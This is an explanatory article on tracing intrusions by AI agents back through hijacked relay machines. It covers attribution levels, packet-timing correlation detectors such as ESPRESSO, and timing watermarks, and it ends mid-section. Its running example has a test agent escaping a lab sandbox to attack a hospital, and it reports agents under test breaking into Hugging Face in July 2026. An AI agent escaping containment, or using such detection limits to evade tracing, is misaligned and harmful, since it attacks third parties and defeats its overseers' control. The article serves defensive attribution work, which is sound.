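# Tracing an AI agent's actions back through hijacked machines

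## What it means to trace an act to an AI system

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it run commands on computers, open network connections, read the results and choose the next step. When an agent breaks into a machine, investigators want to know where the commands came from and which AI system produced them. Security researchers call this work attribution. One difficulty predates AI. Intruders usually reach a victim through other people's machines that they have already hijacked, so the victim's records lead only to the last of those machines. AI agents add another difficulty. An investigator who traces an attack back to the machine where it began may find a server that runs hundreds of agents at once, and must still establish which model gave the commands, which version it was and what task it was carrying out.

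### The chain

Suppose a lab is testing an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet. The agent gets out and hijacks a shop's web server. Through that server it hijacks a workstation at a university, and from the workstation it attacks a hospital's database. The web server and the workstation are relays, machines that pass the agent's commands onward. Researchers call a hijacked relay a stepping stone. The sequence of relays between the agent and its victim is the chain, and each organization involved can observe only its own part of it.

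| Party | Connections it can observe | What else it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | university to hospital | the commands that reached the database |
| University | shop to university, university to hospital | whatever records survive on the workstation |
| Shop | lab to shop, shop to university | whatever records survive on the web server |
| Lab | lab to shop | the agent's own record of its commands and their results |

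The hospital can establish only that the packets came from the university. Wang (2004) points out in *The Loop Fallacy and Serialization in Tracing Intrusion Connections through Stepping Stones* that even IP traceback, a family of techniques for finding where packets with forged sender addresses really came from, gets no further than the last relay. The lab has by far the fullest account, but its staff may not know there is anything to look for.

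Wang describes a chain as an ordered list of connections c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, in which cᵢ runs from host Hᵢ to host Hᵢ₊₁. Tracing the chain means starting from one connection, finding the rest, and putting them all in order. The ordering is trivial if the chain passes through each relay only once. Suppose instead that the agent, having reached the university, goes on through a library's server and a hotel's, returns to the same university workstation and only then attacks the hospital. The university now finds two incoming connections that belong to the chain, one from the shop and one from the hotel. If its staff can see only their own network, they cannot tell which of the two leads towards the lab. Wang proves that even a perfect list of the connections does not determine their order. The order can be recovered, without synchronised clocks, if it is known for every relay which incoming connection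 fed which outgoing one.

All this assumes a live connection at every step. Store-and-forward relays hold messages until the other side collects them, so no live connection runs through them.

Where an investigator can watch the chain also matters. *A research survey in stepping-stone intrusion detection* numbers the machines from Host 0, the intruder's, to Host N, the victim's, and places the detector on a host in between, where it can compare that host's incoming and outgoing connections. Zhang and Paxson (2000), in *Detecting Stepping Stones*, place the detector on the link between a whole site and the internet. They distinguish the direct case, in which the observer sees the connections on both sides of one relay, from the indirect case, in which unseen relays lie between the two connections being compared. A hospital and a lab that compare their traffic are in the indirect case, since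 neither has seen the connection from the shop to the university.

### How an agent's command becomes traffic

A model only produces output, so it needs other software to send a packet. Some of its output consists of tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool, such as a command shell, and supply the arguments. The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, executes these calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle for developers who build on Claude models. The harness sends the task and a list of tools, and Claude returns one or more tool calls. The harness runs them and sends back the whole exchange so far with the results added. The cycle repeats until Claude returns a response with no tool calls.

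A run is one attempt at a task, from start to end, and a transcript is the record of the run's reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent" to mean the harness and model working together. An investigator has to distinguish the harness from the model, because they can run on different machines with different owners.

The address a victim sees depends on where the tool call runs. According to Anthropic, most tool calls, including shell commands and file edits, run on the customer's side. These connections come from the customer's machine, so the victim finds no trace of Anthropic's network, even though an Anthropic model chose every command. Anthropic's own servers run some other tools, including web search and web fetching. A customer can also rent sandboxes from a third company. E2B, one such company, explains in *Do you publish egress IP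 ranges (CIDRs)?* that its sandbox traffic leaves from temporary, rotating addresses and that no plan includes a fixed one.

Even an IP address known to belong to an AI company identifies only the company. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* lists the addresses from which some of its products contact outside services, and warns that they identify an OpenAI-operated network, not a specific user or workspace. Anthropic's *Network requirements* gives a block of 2,048 addresses for Claude Tag, a product through which Claude reaches a customer's own services. Anthropic's services share the block, no organisation can have its own address, and every request from a sandbox to a customer's service passes through one proxy. This is precise enough for a firewall administrator, but an investigator needs the company's records of which run opened which connection.

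### Levels of attribution

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes between attribution to a machine, to the person who started the intrusion, and to the party ultimately responsible. Lin's example is an attack on a US defence computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the computer of an 84-year-old in Arkansas, which an intruder named George has hijacked from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group whose head recently dined with a friend in Russia's security service. Investigators who traced the attack to the Arkansas computer would still have to identify George and then establish who George was working for.

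With an agent nobody sits at the keyboard, and the place that George occupies in Lin's scheme comes apart into several. An attribution can reach:

- the last machine in the chain;
- the first machine;
- the account or credential under which the agent ran;
- the operator, the person or organisation that set the agent to work;
- the model;
- the checkpoint, meaning one saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts);
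- the run.

The victim's logs record the last machine in the chain. Tracing the chain back to the first machine requires surviving records at every relay and permission to read them. Lin's investigators can subpoena the internet provider for the name of the subscriber behind an address, but the provider may keep records of which customer had which address only briefly, or many customers may share one address. If the relay had been in Brazil, the investigators might have needed Brazilian consent to examine it.

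The first machine may serve many accounts, and many runs may share one credential. OpenAI reports that until early July 2026, many workloads in its research environment shared, by design, one credential for the service that supplied their software packages. An account also doesn't identify its operator, because credentials can be stolen. Lin compares the problem to a fatal road accident in which the police can identify the car but not the driver. Lin also recounts how the security company Mandiant traced years of espionage to a group it named APT1. Mandiant was confident about the online personas of several members but far less certain of their real names.

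An investigator can learn who operated an agent without learning which model it used, or the reverse. An operator can switch a harness from one model to another, and anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whether the model was hosted or open-weight. A model's name can also cover many checkpoints, since labs save versions throughout training, and a single checkpoint can drive many runs at once. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents in the July 2026 case at about 1,200, in separate sandboxes, so identifying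 the model still left many runs to search. To learn what task an agent had and what reasoning came before the attack, an investigator has to read the transcript of its run.

How far an investigator has to trace an act depends on the purpose. To stop an attack in progress, the hospital needs only an address to block. A prosecutor needs to identify a person, and a lab that wants to train the behaviour away needs the checkpoint and the transcript.

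Identifying the model does not show who is responsible. The same model might send the same commands to the hospital because a customer told it to, because a thief was using the customer's key, or because a researcher gave it a test and it went far outside the task. Lin treats ultimate responsibility as largely a matter of law, policy and politics. When a warship fires on another country's vessel, convention holds the state responsible unless it can show that the captain acted alone. Lin found no comparably clear rule for cyber incidents, and thought one could plausibly blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia for what George did.

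### Evidence and its errors

The evidence for this is scattered among people who may never have dealt with one another. An observer of network traffic can record addresses, the times and sizes of packets, and their contents if they are unencrypted. These records can connect one machine to the next. Host records are the logs and files on the relays and on the victim's machine. An investigator may learn from them which program opened which connection, if the intruder has not altered them.

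Indicators are traces that one party can search for in another's records, such as a credential, a hostname, an account or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Mandiant used indicators to tie machines to APT1. Indicators can also make it unnecessary to trace the relays. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two inquiries by finding the same credentials, hostname and outside account in both sets of records.

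A lab's own logs are the transcripts and the egress log, which records connections leaving the lab's network. These logs can tie a connection to a particular checkpoint and run. Lin observes that an institution that monitors the traffic in and out of its network may also be able to show that it was not the source of an intrusion that seemed to come from it.

Most of the research on chains concerns traffic. In this research, a flow is the packets of one network connection, with their times, sizes and directions. (Zhang and Paxson use the word for one direction only.) Flow correlation means deciding from timing and size whether two flows carry the same session.

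Suppose the university recorded 40 incoming and 25 outgoing flows during the hour of the attack, which makes 1,000 possible pairs. Ten of these pairs are linked, meaning that both flows carry the same session. A detector flags 9 of the 10 linked pairs and, by mistake, 5 of the 990 unlinked pairs. Its true positive rate, the share of linked pairs that it flags, is 9/10, or 90 per cent. Its false positive rate, the share of unlinked pairs that it flags, is 5/990, or about 0.5 per cent. The base rate, the share of all examined pairs that are linked, is 1 per cent. The staff now have 14 flagged pairs to investigate, and more than a third of them are mistakes despite the low false positive rate.

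Zhang and Paxson warn that a detector can become unusable if it raises more false alarms than people can check by hand, and that intruders can exploit the links it misses. They also found that many people at large sites routinely log in through intermediate machines for legitimate reasons. Nine of the ten linked pairs at the university may belong to staff working from home, and a detector would be correct to flag all nine because they are linked.

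### Tracing before timing methods

The earliest tracing systems followed logins. *DIDS (Distributed Intrusion Detection System)* (Snapp, 1992) described a prototype in which a central director analysed reports from monitors on individual computers and on the local network. One of its aims was to follow a user from machine to machine, even when the user took a new user name on each. Wang puts *Caller ID System in the Internet Environment* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 1993) in the same class. Both systems were weak because they relied on login records from the relays, the machines an intruder works through. An intruder with full control of a relay can delete, disguise or forge its records, and capable intruders try to get that control.

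Comparing packet contents removed the dependence on the relay's logs, since a monitor on the network can record traffic whatever the intruder does to them. The intruder's commands and the replies to them travel over every connection in the chain. Zhang and Paxson credit Staniford-Chen and Heberlein with the first paper to address stepping stones, in 1995. Their method divided the traffic into periods, summarised the contents of each, for example by how often each character occurred, and looked for connections with similar summaries.

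The matches were never perfect, even on readable traffic. Software on the relay may translate some characters. The outgoing connection lags behind the incoming one, so a command can fall into different time periods on the two connections. If an intruder attacks two victims at once through the same relay, the incoming traffic mixes both attacks, and neither outgoing connection matches it exactly.

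Researchers could work around such flaws, but not around encryption. Once intruders used Secure Shell (SSH), a program for encrypted remote login, a network monitor could no longer read the contents it needed to compare. But encryption hides commands only from observers between the machines. The hospital's logs and the lab's transcript may still contain the commands in readable form, in which case the hospital and the lab can compare them if they cooperate.

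An observer in the middle of the chain could still see when each packet passed and how large it was. Zhang and Paxson's detector used only timing and size, which also meant they didn't have to capture whole packets. By 2004, Wang could list two more methods based on packet timing.

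## Matching the traffic that enters and leaves a relay

The university in the example recorded 40 incoming and 25 outgoing flows, and its staff want to know which of them carry the same session. A matching method is passive if the observer records traffic without altering it, so the staff can apply such a method to stored records days later.

### Pauses that end together

Zhang and Paxson based their detector on how people type. Earlier measurements of internet traffic had shown that about a quarter of keystroke packets come at least half a second after the previous one, and 1.6 per cent at least ten seconds after. A remote login session therefore pauses often, at moments that depend on what the user is thinking and how long each command takes. If a relay passes the session on, its incoming and outgoing connections resume at almost the same time after each pause.

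A connection counts as idle once it has carried no new data for more than 0.5 seconds. Retransmitted packets don't count as new data, nor do keep-alive packets, which only hold a connection open. The idle period ends when the next packet with data appears. Two idle periods, one on each connection, coincide if they end within 80 milliseconds of each other. Zhang and Paxson compare the ends of idle periods because a burst of data starts at nearly the same time on both connections. A slow connection takes longer to finish sending the burst, so the next idle period starts later on that connection.

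The detector flags a pair of connections as linked if the pair meets all of these conditions:

- The number of coincidences, divided by the number of idle periods on whichever connection has fewer, is at least 0.3.
- For traffic travelling in one direction, the same connection always resumes first.
- Enough coincidences occur in a row: at least two in the direct case, where the observer sees both sides of one relay, and at least four in the indirect case, where unseen relays lie between the two connections.
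- The length of that run, divided by the same number of idle periods, is at least 2 per cent in the direct case and 4 per cent in the indirect case.

Zhang and Paxson added the percentage condition after finding that very long connections eventually produce a run of coincidences by chance. Before scoring, they discard pairs in which both connections enter the site or both leave it, because these are not the two sides of a relay at that site. They also discard a pair if the connection that started first ended first, because an intruder has to open the login nearer their own machine before the next one and normally keeps it open longer.

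Suppose idle periods on one of the university's incoming flows end at 1.20, 4.75, 9.10 and 15.32 seconds. The table compares these times with those of two outgoing flows, one that carries the same session and one that doesn't.

| Incoming (s) | Linked outgoing (s) | Difference | Unrelated outgoing (s) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.26 | 60 ms | 2.40 | 1,200 ms |
| 4.75 | 4.80 | 50 ms | 4.79 | 40 ms |
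| 9.10 | 9.18 | 80 ms | 11.65 | 2,550 ms |
| 15.32 | 15.36 | 40 ms | 15.27 | 50 ms, outgoing first |

The linked flow meets every condition. All four idle periods coincide, though the third only just does, so the ratio is 4/4, or 1. The incoming flow resumes first each time, and four consecutive coincidences are enough even for the indirect case. The unrelated flow has two accidental coincidences, so its ratio is 2/4, or 0.5, well above the required 0.3. It still fails because the incoming flow resumes first in one coincidence and the outgoing flow in the other, and the two coincidences aren't consecutive.

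Zhang and Paxson tested the detector on traffic recorded at the internet links of two institutions. One trace covered a day of remote logins at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with 3,831 connections, and the other covered five and a half hours at the University of California, Berkeley, with 7,319. The logins used Telnet and Rlogin, older programs that send everything unencrypted, so they could check the detector against the contents. They searched for lines of output that appeared exactly twice in a whole trace, picked out pairs of connections that shared several such lines, and read those pairs themselves.

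At the laboratory, this search turned up 23 linked pairs. The detector found 21 of them and flagged nothing by mistake. The two it missed had lasted 15 and 34 seconds, too short to contain many pauses. At the university, the search turned up 47 linked pairs. The detector found 42 of these and flagged 32 others, and when Zhang and Paxson read those 32, they found that every one was a real relay. The search had missed some of them because the users were running a chat program that kept moving the cursor. The detector, which ignored the contents of the traffic, therefore found more links at the university than the content search did. Since the search had missed so many links, the detector may also have missed some that nobody knew about.

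The requirement for several coincidences in a row matters most in the indirect case. On the Berkeley trace, requiring only one coincidence produced 2,486 false positives. Requiring two in a row cut these to 134, and requiring four removed them all without losing a real link. Requiring more than four made the detector miss real links. Widening the 80-millisecond limit to 160 brought back 28 false positives even with four in a row. In the direct case, two were enough because both connections have to touch the same machine, which leaves far fewer pairs to compare.

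A hospital and a lab comparing their records would need the longer run and clocks that agreed to within a fraction of 80 milliseconds. Zhang and Paxson avoided the clock problem by observing traffic at only one place.

Some coincidences occur without a relay. In one of Zhang and Paxson's traces, a user had two sessions open on the same remote machine, both running a mail program that had begun sending small chunks of data about once a second. The intervals differed slightly, so the sessions' timing drifted in and out of alignment, and an early version of the detector mistook them for a relay. The rule about consecutive coincidences removed this error, but other software that sends data at regular intervals could cause similar ones.

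The detector can miss a real link when the machines are far apart. Another user regularly logged in from Berkeley to a site in Asia and from there back to Berkeley, and the round trip took several times longer than the detector's 80-millisecond limit.

Zhang and Paxson had expected most detected relays to be the work of intruders, but they found more than 100 legitimate ones a day at Berkeley alone. Some people needed to reach machines that accepted logins only from Berkeley's computers. Others, out of habit, opened each new login from whatever machine they were already using. A site that runs such a detector therefore needs rules about which relays it allows.

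An AI agent's traffic may well stop and start as a human typist's does, because the harness sends no new command while it waits for the model's next tool call. These pauses would often exceed half a second. But if the agent starts a long script on the relay, the traffic may run for minutes without a usable pause. Zhang and Paxson studied interactive sessions and left continuous traffic for later work.

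### Delays from one packet to the next

A detector that uses only the ends of long pauses ignores most of the timing information, so it needs a fairly long session. *A highly optimized flow-correlation attack* (Elices and Pérez-González, 2013) instead uses the delay between each packet and the next.

Suppose the four packets that ended the idle periods in the example were the only packets on each flow. The delays between packets are then 3.55, 4.35 and 6.22 seconds on the incoming flow, and 3.54, 4.38 and 6.18 seconds on the linked outgoing flow. They differ by a few hundredths of a second because of jitter, which means the network held some packets up slightly longer than others. Each delay is the difference between two packet times from the same clock, so any constant difference between two clocks cancels out. A hospital and a lab could therefore compare delays even if one of their clocks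 were several seconds fast.

There are two possible explanations for each outgoing delay. If the flows are linked, it is the corresponding incoming delay plus some jitter. If they aren't, it is an ordinary delay from somebody else's session. The detector calculates how probable the observed delay is under each explanation, divides one by the other, and multiplies the results for all the delays:

Λ = [f(d₁ − c₁) / g(d₁)] × [f(d₂ − c₂) / g(d₂)] × … × [f(dₙ − cₙ) / g(dₙ)]

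Here cᵢ and dᵢ are the i-th delays on the incoming and outgoing flows. The function f is the probability density of jitter, and g is the probability density of delays in ordinary traffic. The detector flags the pair if the likelihood ratio Λ exceeds a threshold. An analyst can set the threshold by scoring many pairs known to be unlinked and choosing the value that gives an acceptable false positive rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test has a higher true positive rate at the same false positive rate, but only if f and g are correct and the delays are independent of one another.

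To find f, Elices and Pérez-González measured packet delays between pairs of machines on several continents. No single curve fitted every route best. They settled on the Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and allows for occasional large values:

f(x) = 1 / (πσ(1 + (x/σ)²))

The scale σ is larger on networks with more jitter. For g they used recorded traffic from Dartmouth College, ignoring delays under 10 milliseconds on the view that packets so close together are really parts of one. Logins over SSH fitted a Pareto distribution, in which long delays are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. With x in seconds, their fitted version is:

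g(x) = 0.86 × 0.01^0.86 / x^1.86

This example uses a σ of 5 milliseconds, chosen for illustration. The linked flow's first delay, 3.54 seconds against 3.55, gives f = 12.7 and g = 0.00156, a ratio of about 8,200. The other two delays give ratios of about 1,600 and 1,800, and the product of all three is about 24 billion. The unrelated flow in the table has delays of 2.39, 6.86 and 3.62 seconds. Its ratios are 0.36, 0.55 and 0.16, and their product is 0.03.

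Nearly all of this evidence comes from long pauses. Few delays in ordinary traffic fall within a hundredth of a second of 3.55 seconds, so a match there is unlikely to be a coincidence. Delays of around 20 milliseconds are common, so if a 20-millisecond delay on the incoming flow corresponds to a 22-millisecond delay on the outgoing flow, the ratio is only about 3.

The odds that the two flows are linked depend on the base rate as well as the 24 billion. The multiplication is also valid only if the delays are independent of each other, and real delays are not. In simulations, Elices and Pérez-González found that dependence between successive amounts of jitter slightly reduced the detector's performance.

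Elices and Pérez-González simulated a relay in Oregon that forwarded SSH traffic from Virginia to California, using delays measured on that route. With 21 packets, the detector caught 98.6 per cent of linked pairs at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That false positive rate is uncertain because it is based on about ten errors in a million trials, and the researchers warn that estimates of rates this low are inaccurate. With only six packets, the detector caught 89 per cent of linked pairs at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, which is estimated from more errors.

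The number of packets needed depends heavily on jitter. Elices and Pérez-González also simulated connections through Tor, an anonymity network that passes each user's traffic through several relays run by volunteers. The standard deviation of the delay was 340 milliseconds over Tor, compared with 4 milliseconds on the Oregon route. To catch 89 per cent of linked pairs at the same false positive rate, the detector needed about 250 delays instead of five.

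They then rented three cloud machines in the same places and sent recorded SSH sessions through the one in Oregon a thousand times. They scored this test by the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair gets a higher Λ than a randomly chosen unlinked one. That chance was 0.9987 with six packets, almost the same as in simulation. On the live Tor network, the detector did worse than in simulation.

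The formula also assumes that the i-th packet going out corresponds to the i-th packet coming in. Relays often merge small packets or split large ones, which breaks this correspondence, and one extra packet near the start misaligns all the later pairs. Elices and Pérez-González therefore built a second version. It shifts one flow in time to account for the travel time, pairs each incoming packet with the nearest outgoing one, and treats any packet without a close enough match as lost. An investigator who doesn't know the travel time can try many shifts and keep the one with the highest score.

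### Neural networks that learn to match

Tor became the main testing ground for flow correlation, because an observer who can match traffic entering Tor with traffic leaving it can link a user to a website. The statistical methods worked poorly with Tor's jitter. *DeepCorr* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2018) replaced hand-chosen formulas with a neural network that learned from examples how Tor alters a flow.

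The input is a grid of eight rows. For each of the two flows, it holds the delays and sizes of the first 300 packets in each direction. The rows are paired, so that the incoming flow's upstream delays sit above the outgoing flow's upstream delays. The network first scans each pair of rows for patterns common to both, then combines the results across all eight rows and produces a number between 0 and 1. The detector flags the two flows as linked if this number exceeds a threshold. For training and testing, Nasr and colleagues visited 50,000 popular websites through Tor and recorded both ends of each connection. They trained the network on half of the connections, using pairs of flows from the same connection and pairs from different connections.

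On the other half, DeepCorr identified about 80 per cent of linked pairs at a false positive rate of 0.001, while earlier statistical methods identified less than 5 per cent. It identified 62 per cent with 100 packets of each flow and 95 per cent with 450. It also worked for websites and routes that were not in the training data. But its scores for linked pairs began to fall after about three weeks as conditions on Tor changed, and a neural network trained three months earlier did much worse.

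Nasr and colleagues also trained a smaller version for hijacked relays. They took flows from recordings of internet backbone traffic, added artificial jitter, and deleted some packets at random. This version was about as good as the best statistical detectors on a steady network, and did better than them when the network lost 1 per cent of packets. The test simulated the relay using only jitter and packet loss, so it is weaker evidence about real relays than the Tor result is about Tor.

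DeepCorr has to run its neural network once for every pair of flows. With 10,000 flows on each side, that is 100 million runs. Oh, Yang and colleagues measured this in 2022 for *DeepCoFFEA* and found that it took five and a half days on one graphics processor. Their system avoids most of this work by running a network on each flow separately to turn it into an embedding, a short list of numbers. Training pushes the embeddings of linked flows closer together and those of unlinked flows apart. To compare two flows, the system then needs only the cosine similarity of their embeddings, a quick calculation that gives 1 when the two lists are proportional to each other. Since traffic looks different at the two ends of Tor, the system uses one network for entering flows and another for leaving flows.

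DeepCoFFEA also cuts each flow into 11 short, overlapping windows, makes an embedding for each, and compares the two flows window by window. A window counts as a vote if the flows match closely enough in it, and the system flags any pair with enough votes. Suppose linked flows match in 95 per cent of windows, unlinked flows match in 10 per cent, and the system requires nine votes out of 11. If the windows were independent, the system would flag about 98 per cent of linked pairs and only about one in 22 million unlinked pairs. The actual gain is smaller because the windows overlap, so a chance match in one makes a chance match in the next more likely.

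With 10,000 flows and a false positive rate of 0.0001, DeepCoFFEA caught 85 per cent of linked pairs, against 8 per cent for DeepCorr, and took roughly a hundredth of the computing time. It also worked on traffic that Oh and colleagues recorded 14 months apart from the training data.

Comparing two embeddings takes little computation, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of flows. *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same embeddings but indexes them, and retrieves only the 32 closest candidates for each window. With about 200,000 flows on each side, this cut the matching stage from 573 seconds to 39 and slightly improved accuracy. Hong and colleagues conclude that the main limit on large-scale matching is now the low base rate, not computing power.

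### ESPRESSO

In *Tracing the Chain* (April 2026), Mathews, Wright and Hopper applied this line of work to hijacked relays. Their detector, ESPRESSO, began as a system for Tor, and they tested it against DeepCoFFEA.

ESPRESSO differs from DeepCorr and DeepCoFFEA mainly in how it describes a flow. Those two process a flow packet by packet, but a relay may combine three incoming packets into one, so the 200th packet on one side may correspond to the 140th on the other. ESPRESSO instead divides the first 36 seconds of each flow into 1,200 intervals of 30 milliseconds. The 200th interval then covers the same stretch of time on both flows, however the relay has repackaged the data.

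ESPRESSO records nine numbers for each interval. Four are packet counts: upstream, downstream, their total, and their difference. Four more are the same measures in bytes, which are useful here because ordinary traffic varies in size, whereas Tor packs everything into fixed-size units. The ninth is a running total of bytes that takes account of direction and summarises the session so far.

ESPRESSO uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to read all 1,200 intervals and produce a series of embeddings, each covering about four and a half seconds. It processes the whole sequence before dividing it into windows, so the embedding of one window can reflect what happened in others, whereas DeepCoFFEA divides the flow first and processes each window separately. ESPRESSO uses the same network for both flows because ordinary traffic lies on both sides of a relay.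 Instead of DeepCoFFEA's vote, a second, smaller network determines whether the flows match from the similarities for all the windows.

Training uses three flows at a time: an anchor, a positive that belongs to the same chain, and a negative from another chain. The triplet loss measures how badly the embeddings are arranged:

L = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin. If m is 0.5 and the positive lies 0.2 from the anchor, a negative 0.9 away gives an L of 0, so training changes nothing. A negative only 0.4 away gives an L of 0.3, and training adjusts the network to pull the positive closer and push the negative back. (ESPRESSO uses cosine similarity instead of distance, with the signs reversed to match.) Most randomly chosen negatives are so far from the anchor that L is already 0, and the network learns nothing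 from them. ESPRESSO therefore selects, within each batch of training examples, the positive farthest from the anchor and the negative closest to it.

No public dataset of relay traffic had the packet-level detail this training requires, so Mathews and colleagues built a simulator. It sets up chains of software containers, each representing one machine, with one to three relays between attacker and target. The attacker sends a burst of data, the target replies, and the attacker waits before sending the next burst. Burst sizes and wait times follow patterns in SSH traffic recorded at a hacking contest. Mathews and colleagues generated at least 10,000 chains for each type of connection and used 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. In the mixed set, each step of a chain uses a randomly chosen protocol.

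The tests covered two positions for the observer. At a single host, the detector compares flows that enter and leave the same machine. At the network boundary, it compares traffic entering the organisation's network with traffic leaving one machine inside it, and there may be other relays between those two points. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.001, on traffic that nobody had altered to prevent matching.

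| Connections in the chain | ESPRESSO, one host | DeepCoFFEA, one host | ESPRESSO, boundary | DeepCoFFEA, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | 0.996 | 0.536 | 0.992 | 0.320 |
| Plain TCP forwarding | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| ICMP (network diagnostic messages) | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.582 |
| Mixed protocols | 0.992 | 0.568 | 0.748 | 0.334 |

ESPRESSO detects linked pairs almost as well at the boundary as on one host if the whole chain uses SSH. On chains that mix protocols, it misses fewer than 1 linked pair in 100 on one host but a quarter of them at the boundary. Many of the additional misses come from chains that include a DNS tunnel, which hides data in requests for internet addresses.

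Stricter limits widen the gap. At a false positive rate of 0.00001, ESPRESSO's true positive rate on SSH is 0.918 at one host and 0.710 at the boundary. On mixed chains it is 0.790 at one host and only 0.174 at the boundary. (The paper's discussion gives 0.790 as the boundary figure, but its tables show that this belongs to the one-host test.)

Most of ESPRESSO's improvement over DeepCoFFEA seems to come from the time intervals and from processing the whole sequence at once. Mathews and colleagues made both changes to DeepCoFFEA but kept its older type of network. At the boundary, with a false positive rate of 0.001, its true positive rate on SSH rose from 0.320 to 0.922. On ICMP it reached 1.000, slightly better than ESPRESSO. ESPRESSO's transformer may still help with mixed chains, where the modified system reached only 0.404 at this false positive rate, although it was slightly ahead of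 ESPRESSO at 0.0001.

Changing the training loss also improved results on mixed chains. The standard loss compares two flows one window at a time. Mathews and colleagues added a term that tracks each number in the embedding across all the windows, so the network also learns from how a flow changes over time. This raised the true positive rate on mixed chains at the boundary from 0.748 to 0.852 in one comparison and to 0.804 in another.

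The main weakness of these results is that all the traffic was simulated, and every unlinked pair consists of flows from two different simulated chains. ESPRESSO was not tested on finding a relay among the web browsing, file transfers, video and database queries that make up most of a real network's traffic. Its false positive rate of 0.001 means that it wrongly matched one in a thousand unlinked pairs of simulated attack flows, and its rate on a university's ordinary traffic is unknown. Mathews and colleagues think that rate could be higher, because administrators' SSH sessions and database connections also come in bursts and might resemble each other by chance. Zhang and Paxson's detector was much cruder, but they measured its errors on all the Telnet and Rlogin traffic at two real institutions.

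The simulated attackers are also simpler than real ones, because they never lengthen or shorten a chain during a session. Mathews and colleagues caution that traffic modelled on a hacking contest may not represent automated movement from machine to machine, which is how an AI agent would build its chain. These studies give no error rates for the detectors described here on an agent's traffic, so a lab that wanted one would have to record its own agents' sessions through test relays and measure it.

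## Marking traffic so that it can be recognised later

Passive methods depend on whatever pattern a session already has. A traffic watermark is a pattern of small delays added to a flow at one point so that a detector elsewhere can recognise the flow after it has passed through relays. A watermark can't be added to past traffic, so it has to be added while the session is live or as a routine precaution.

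*Active Timing-Based Correlation of Perturbed Traffic Flows with Chaff Packets*, by Peng, Ning and colleagues, describes an early system called Sleepy Watermark Tracing, which marked the contents of traffic by injecting characters that a terminal doesn't display. Encryption defeated it, as it defeated other methods that compared contents. A mark made by delaying packets survives encryption, because a relay that forwards packets promptly passes the delay on.

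### Writing one bit into a delay

In 2003 Xinyuan Wang and Douglas Reeves proposed a way to mark encrypted traffic so that it can be recognised after passing through relays. The marker and the detector share a secret, which includes a random selection of packet pairs and the bits to write into them. The marker writes a bit by rounding the delay between the two packets in a pair to a multiple of a fixed step.

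Suppose the step is 400 milliseconds. Even multiples (0, 800, 1,600) stand for 0 and odd multiples (400, 1,200, 2,000) stand for 1. Two chosen packets reach the marker 950 milliseconds apart, and it has to write a 1. It can hold a packet back but can't send one early, so it holds the second packet for 250 milliseconds, which raises the delay between them to 1,200. Jitter then stretches that delay to 1,290 milliseconds by the time the packets reach the detector. The nearest multiple is still 1,200, so the detector reads a 1. If jitter had added 260 milliseconds, making the delay 1,460, the nearest multiple would have been 1,600 and the detector would have read a 0. The detector reads the bit correctly as long as the delay changes by less than half a step, which here is 200 milliseconds.

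Wang and Reeves make each bit more reliable by spreading it over several pairs and rounding the average delay, because random changes to the individual delays partly cancel out. If these changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds, the delay of a single pair stays within the 200-millisecond tolerance about half the time. The average of nine pairs stays within it about 95 per cent of the time, and the average of 16 pairs about 99 per cent.

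Rounding an average is awkward on live traffic, because the marker has to delay some packets before the others have arrived. *Robust Network-Based Attack Attribution through Probabilistic Watermarking of Packet Flows* (2005) notes that the marker must guess, and may then need one long, noticeable delay to correct earlier guesses. The paper's own scheme shifts the delays by a fixed amount instead. For each bit it picks 2m pairs and splits them at random into two groups. Y is half the difference between the groups' average delays, and in unmarked traffic it is as likely to be positive as negative. To write a 1, the marker lengthens every delay in one group by a and shortens every delay in the other by a, which raises Y by a. (It shortens a delay by holding back the first packet of the pair.) To write a 0, it does the reverse. The detector only checks whether Y is positive, and the chance that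 it reads the bit correctly is about

Φ(a√m / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how much the delays vary naturally. In synthetic Telnet traffic, σ was about 800 milliseconds. With a at 600 milliseconds and m at 5, the detector reads about 95 per cent of bits correctly. Halving a to 300 milliseconds requires an m of 20 for the same result, which is four times as many packets.

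A mark needs many bits. Peng and colleagues used 24, with m at 4, which takes 384 packets and delays half of them by 600 milliseconds each. Under the formula, each bit then has a 93 per cent chance of being right, so all 24 would be right in only 19 per cent of marked flows. Detectors therefore accept a few wrong bits. Accepting up to five would catch 99.6 per cent of marked flows on a network without jitter, but it would also flag 0.33 per cent of unmarked flows, because each of their bits has a roughly even chance of matching the mark. Peng and colleagues accepted up to seven, which raises the expected false positive rate to 3.2 per cent.

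The 2005 analysis also shows that, with enough packets, the true positive rate can come as close to 100 per cent as desired and the false positive rate as close to zero, even if the intruder adds random delays. This holds only if those delays have an upper limit, the intruder doesn't know which packets carry the mark, and no packets are added, dropped or reordered. A real session may have too few packets to reach these rates. Park and Reeves (2007), in *Adaptive Timing-based Active Watermarking for Attack Attribution through Stepping Stones*, warn that a mark with fixed settings fails when changes in timing distort it, and propose adapting the settings.

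### Keeping a record of the original timing

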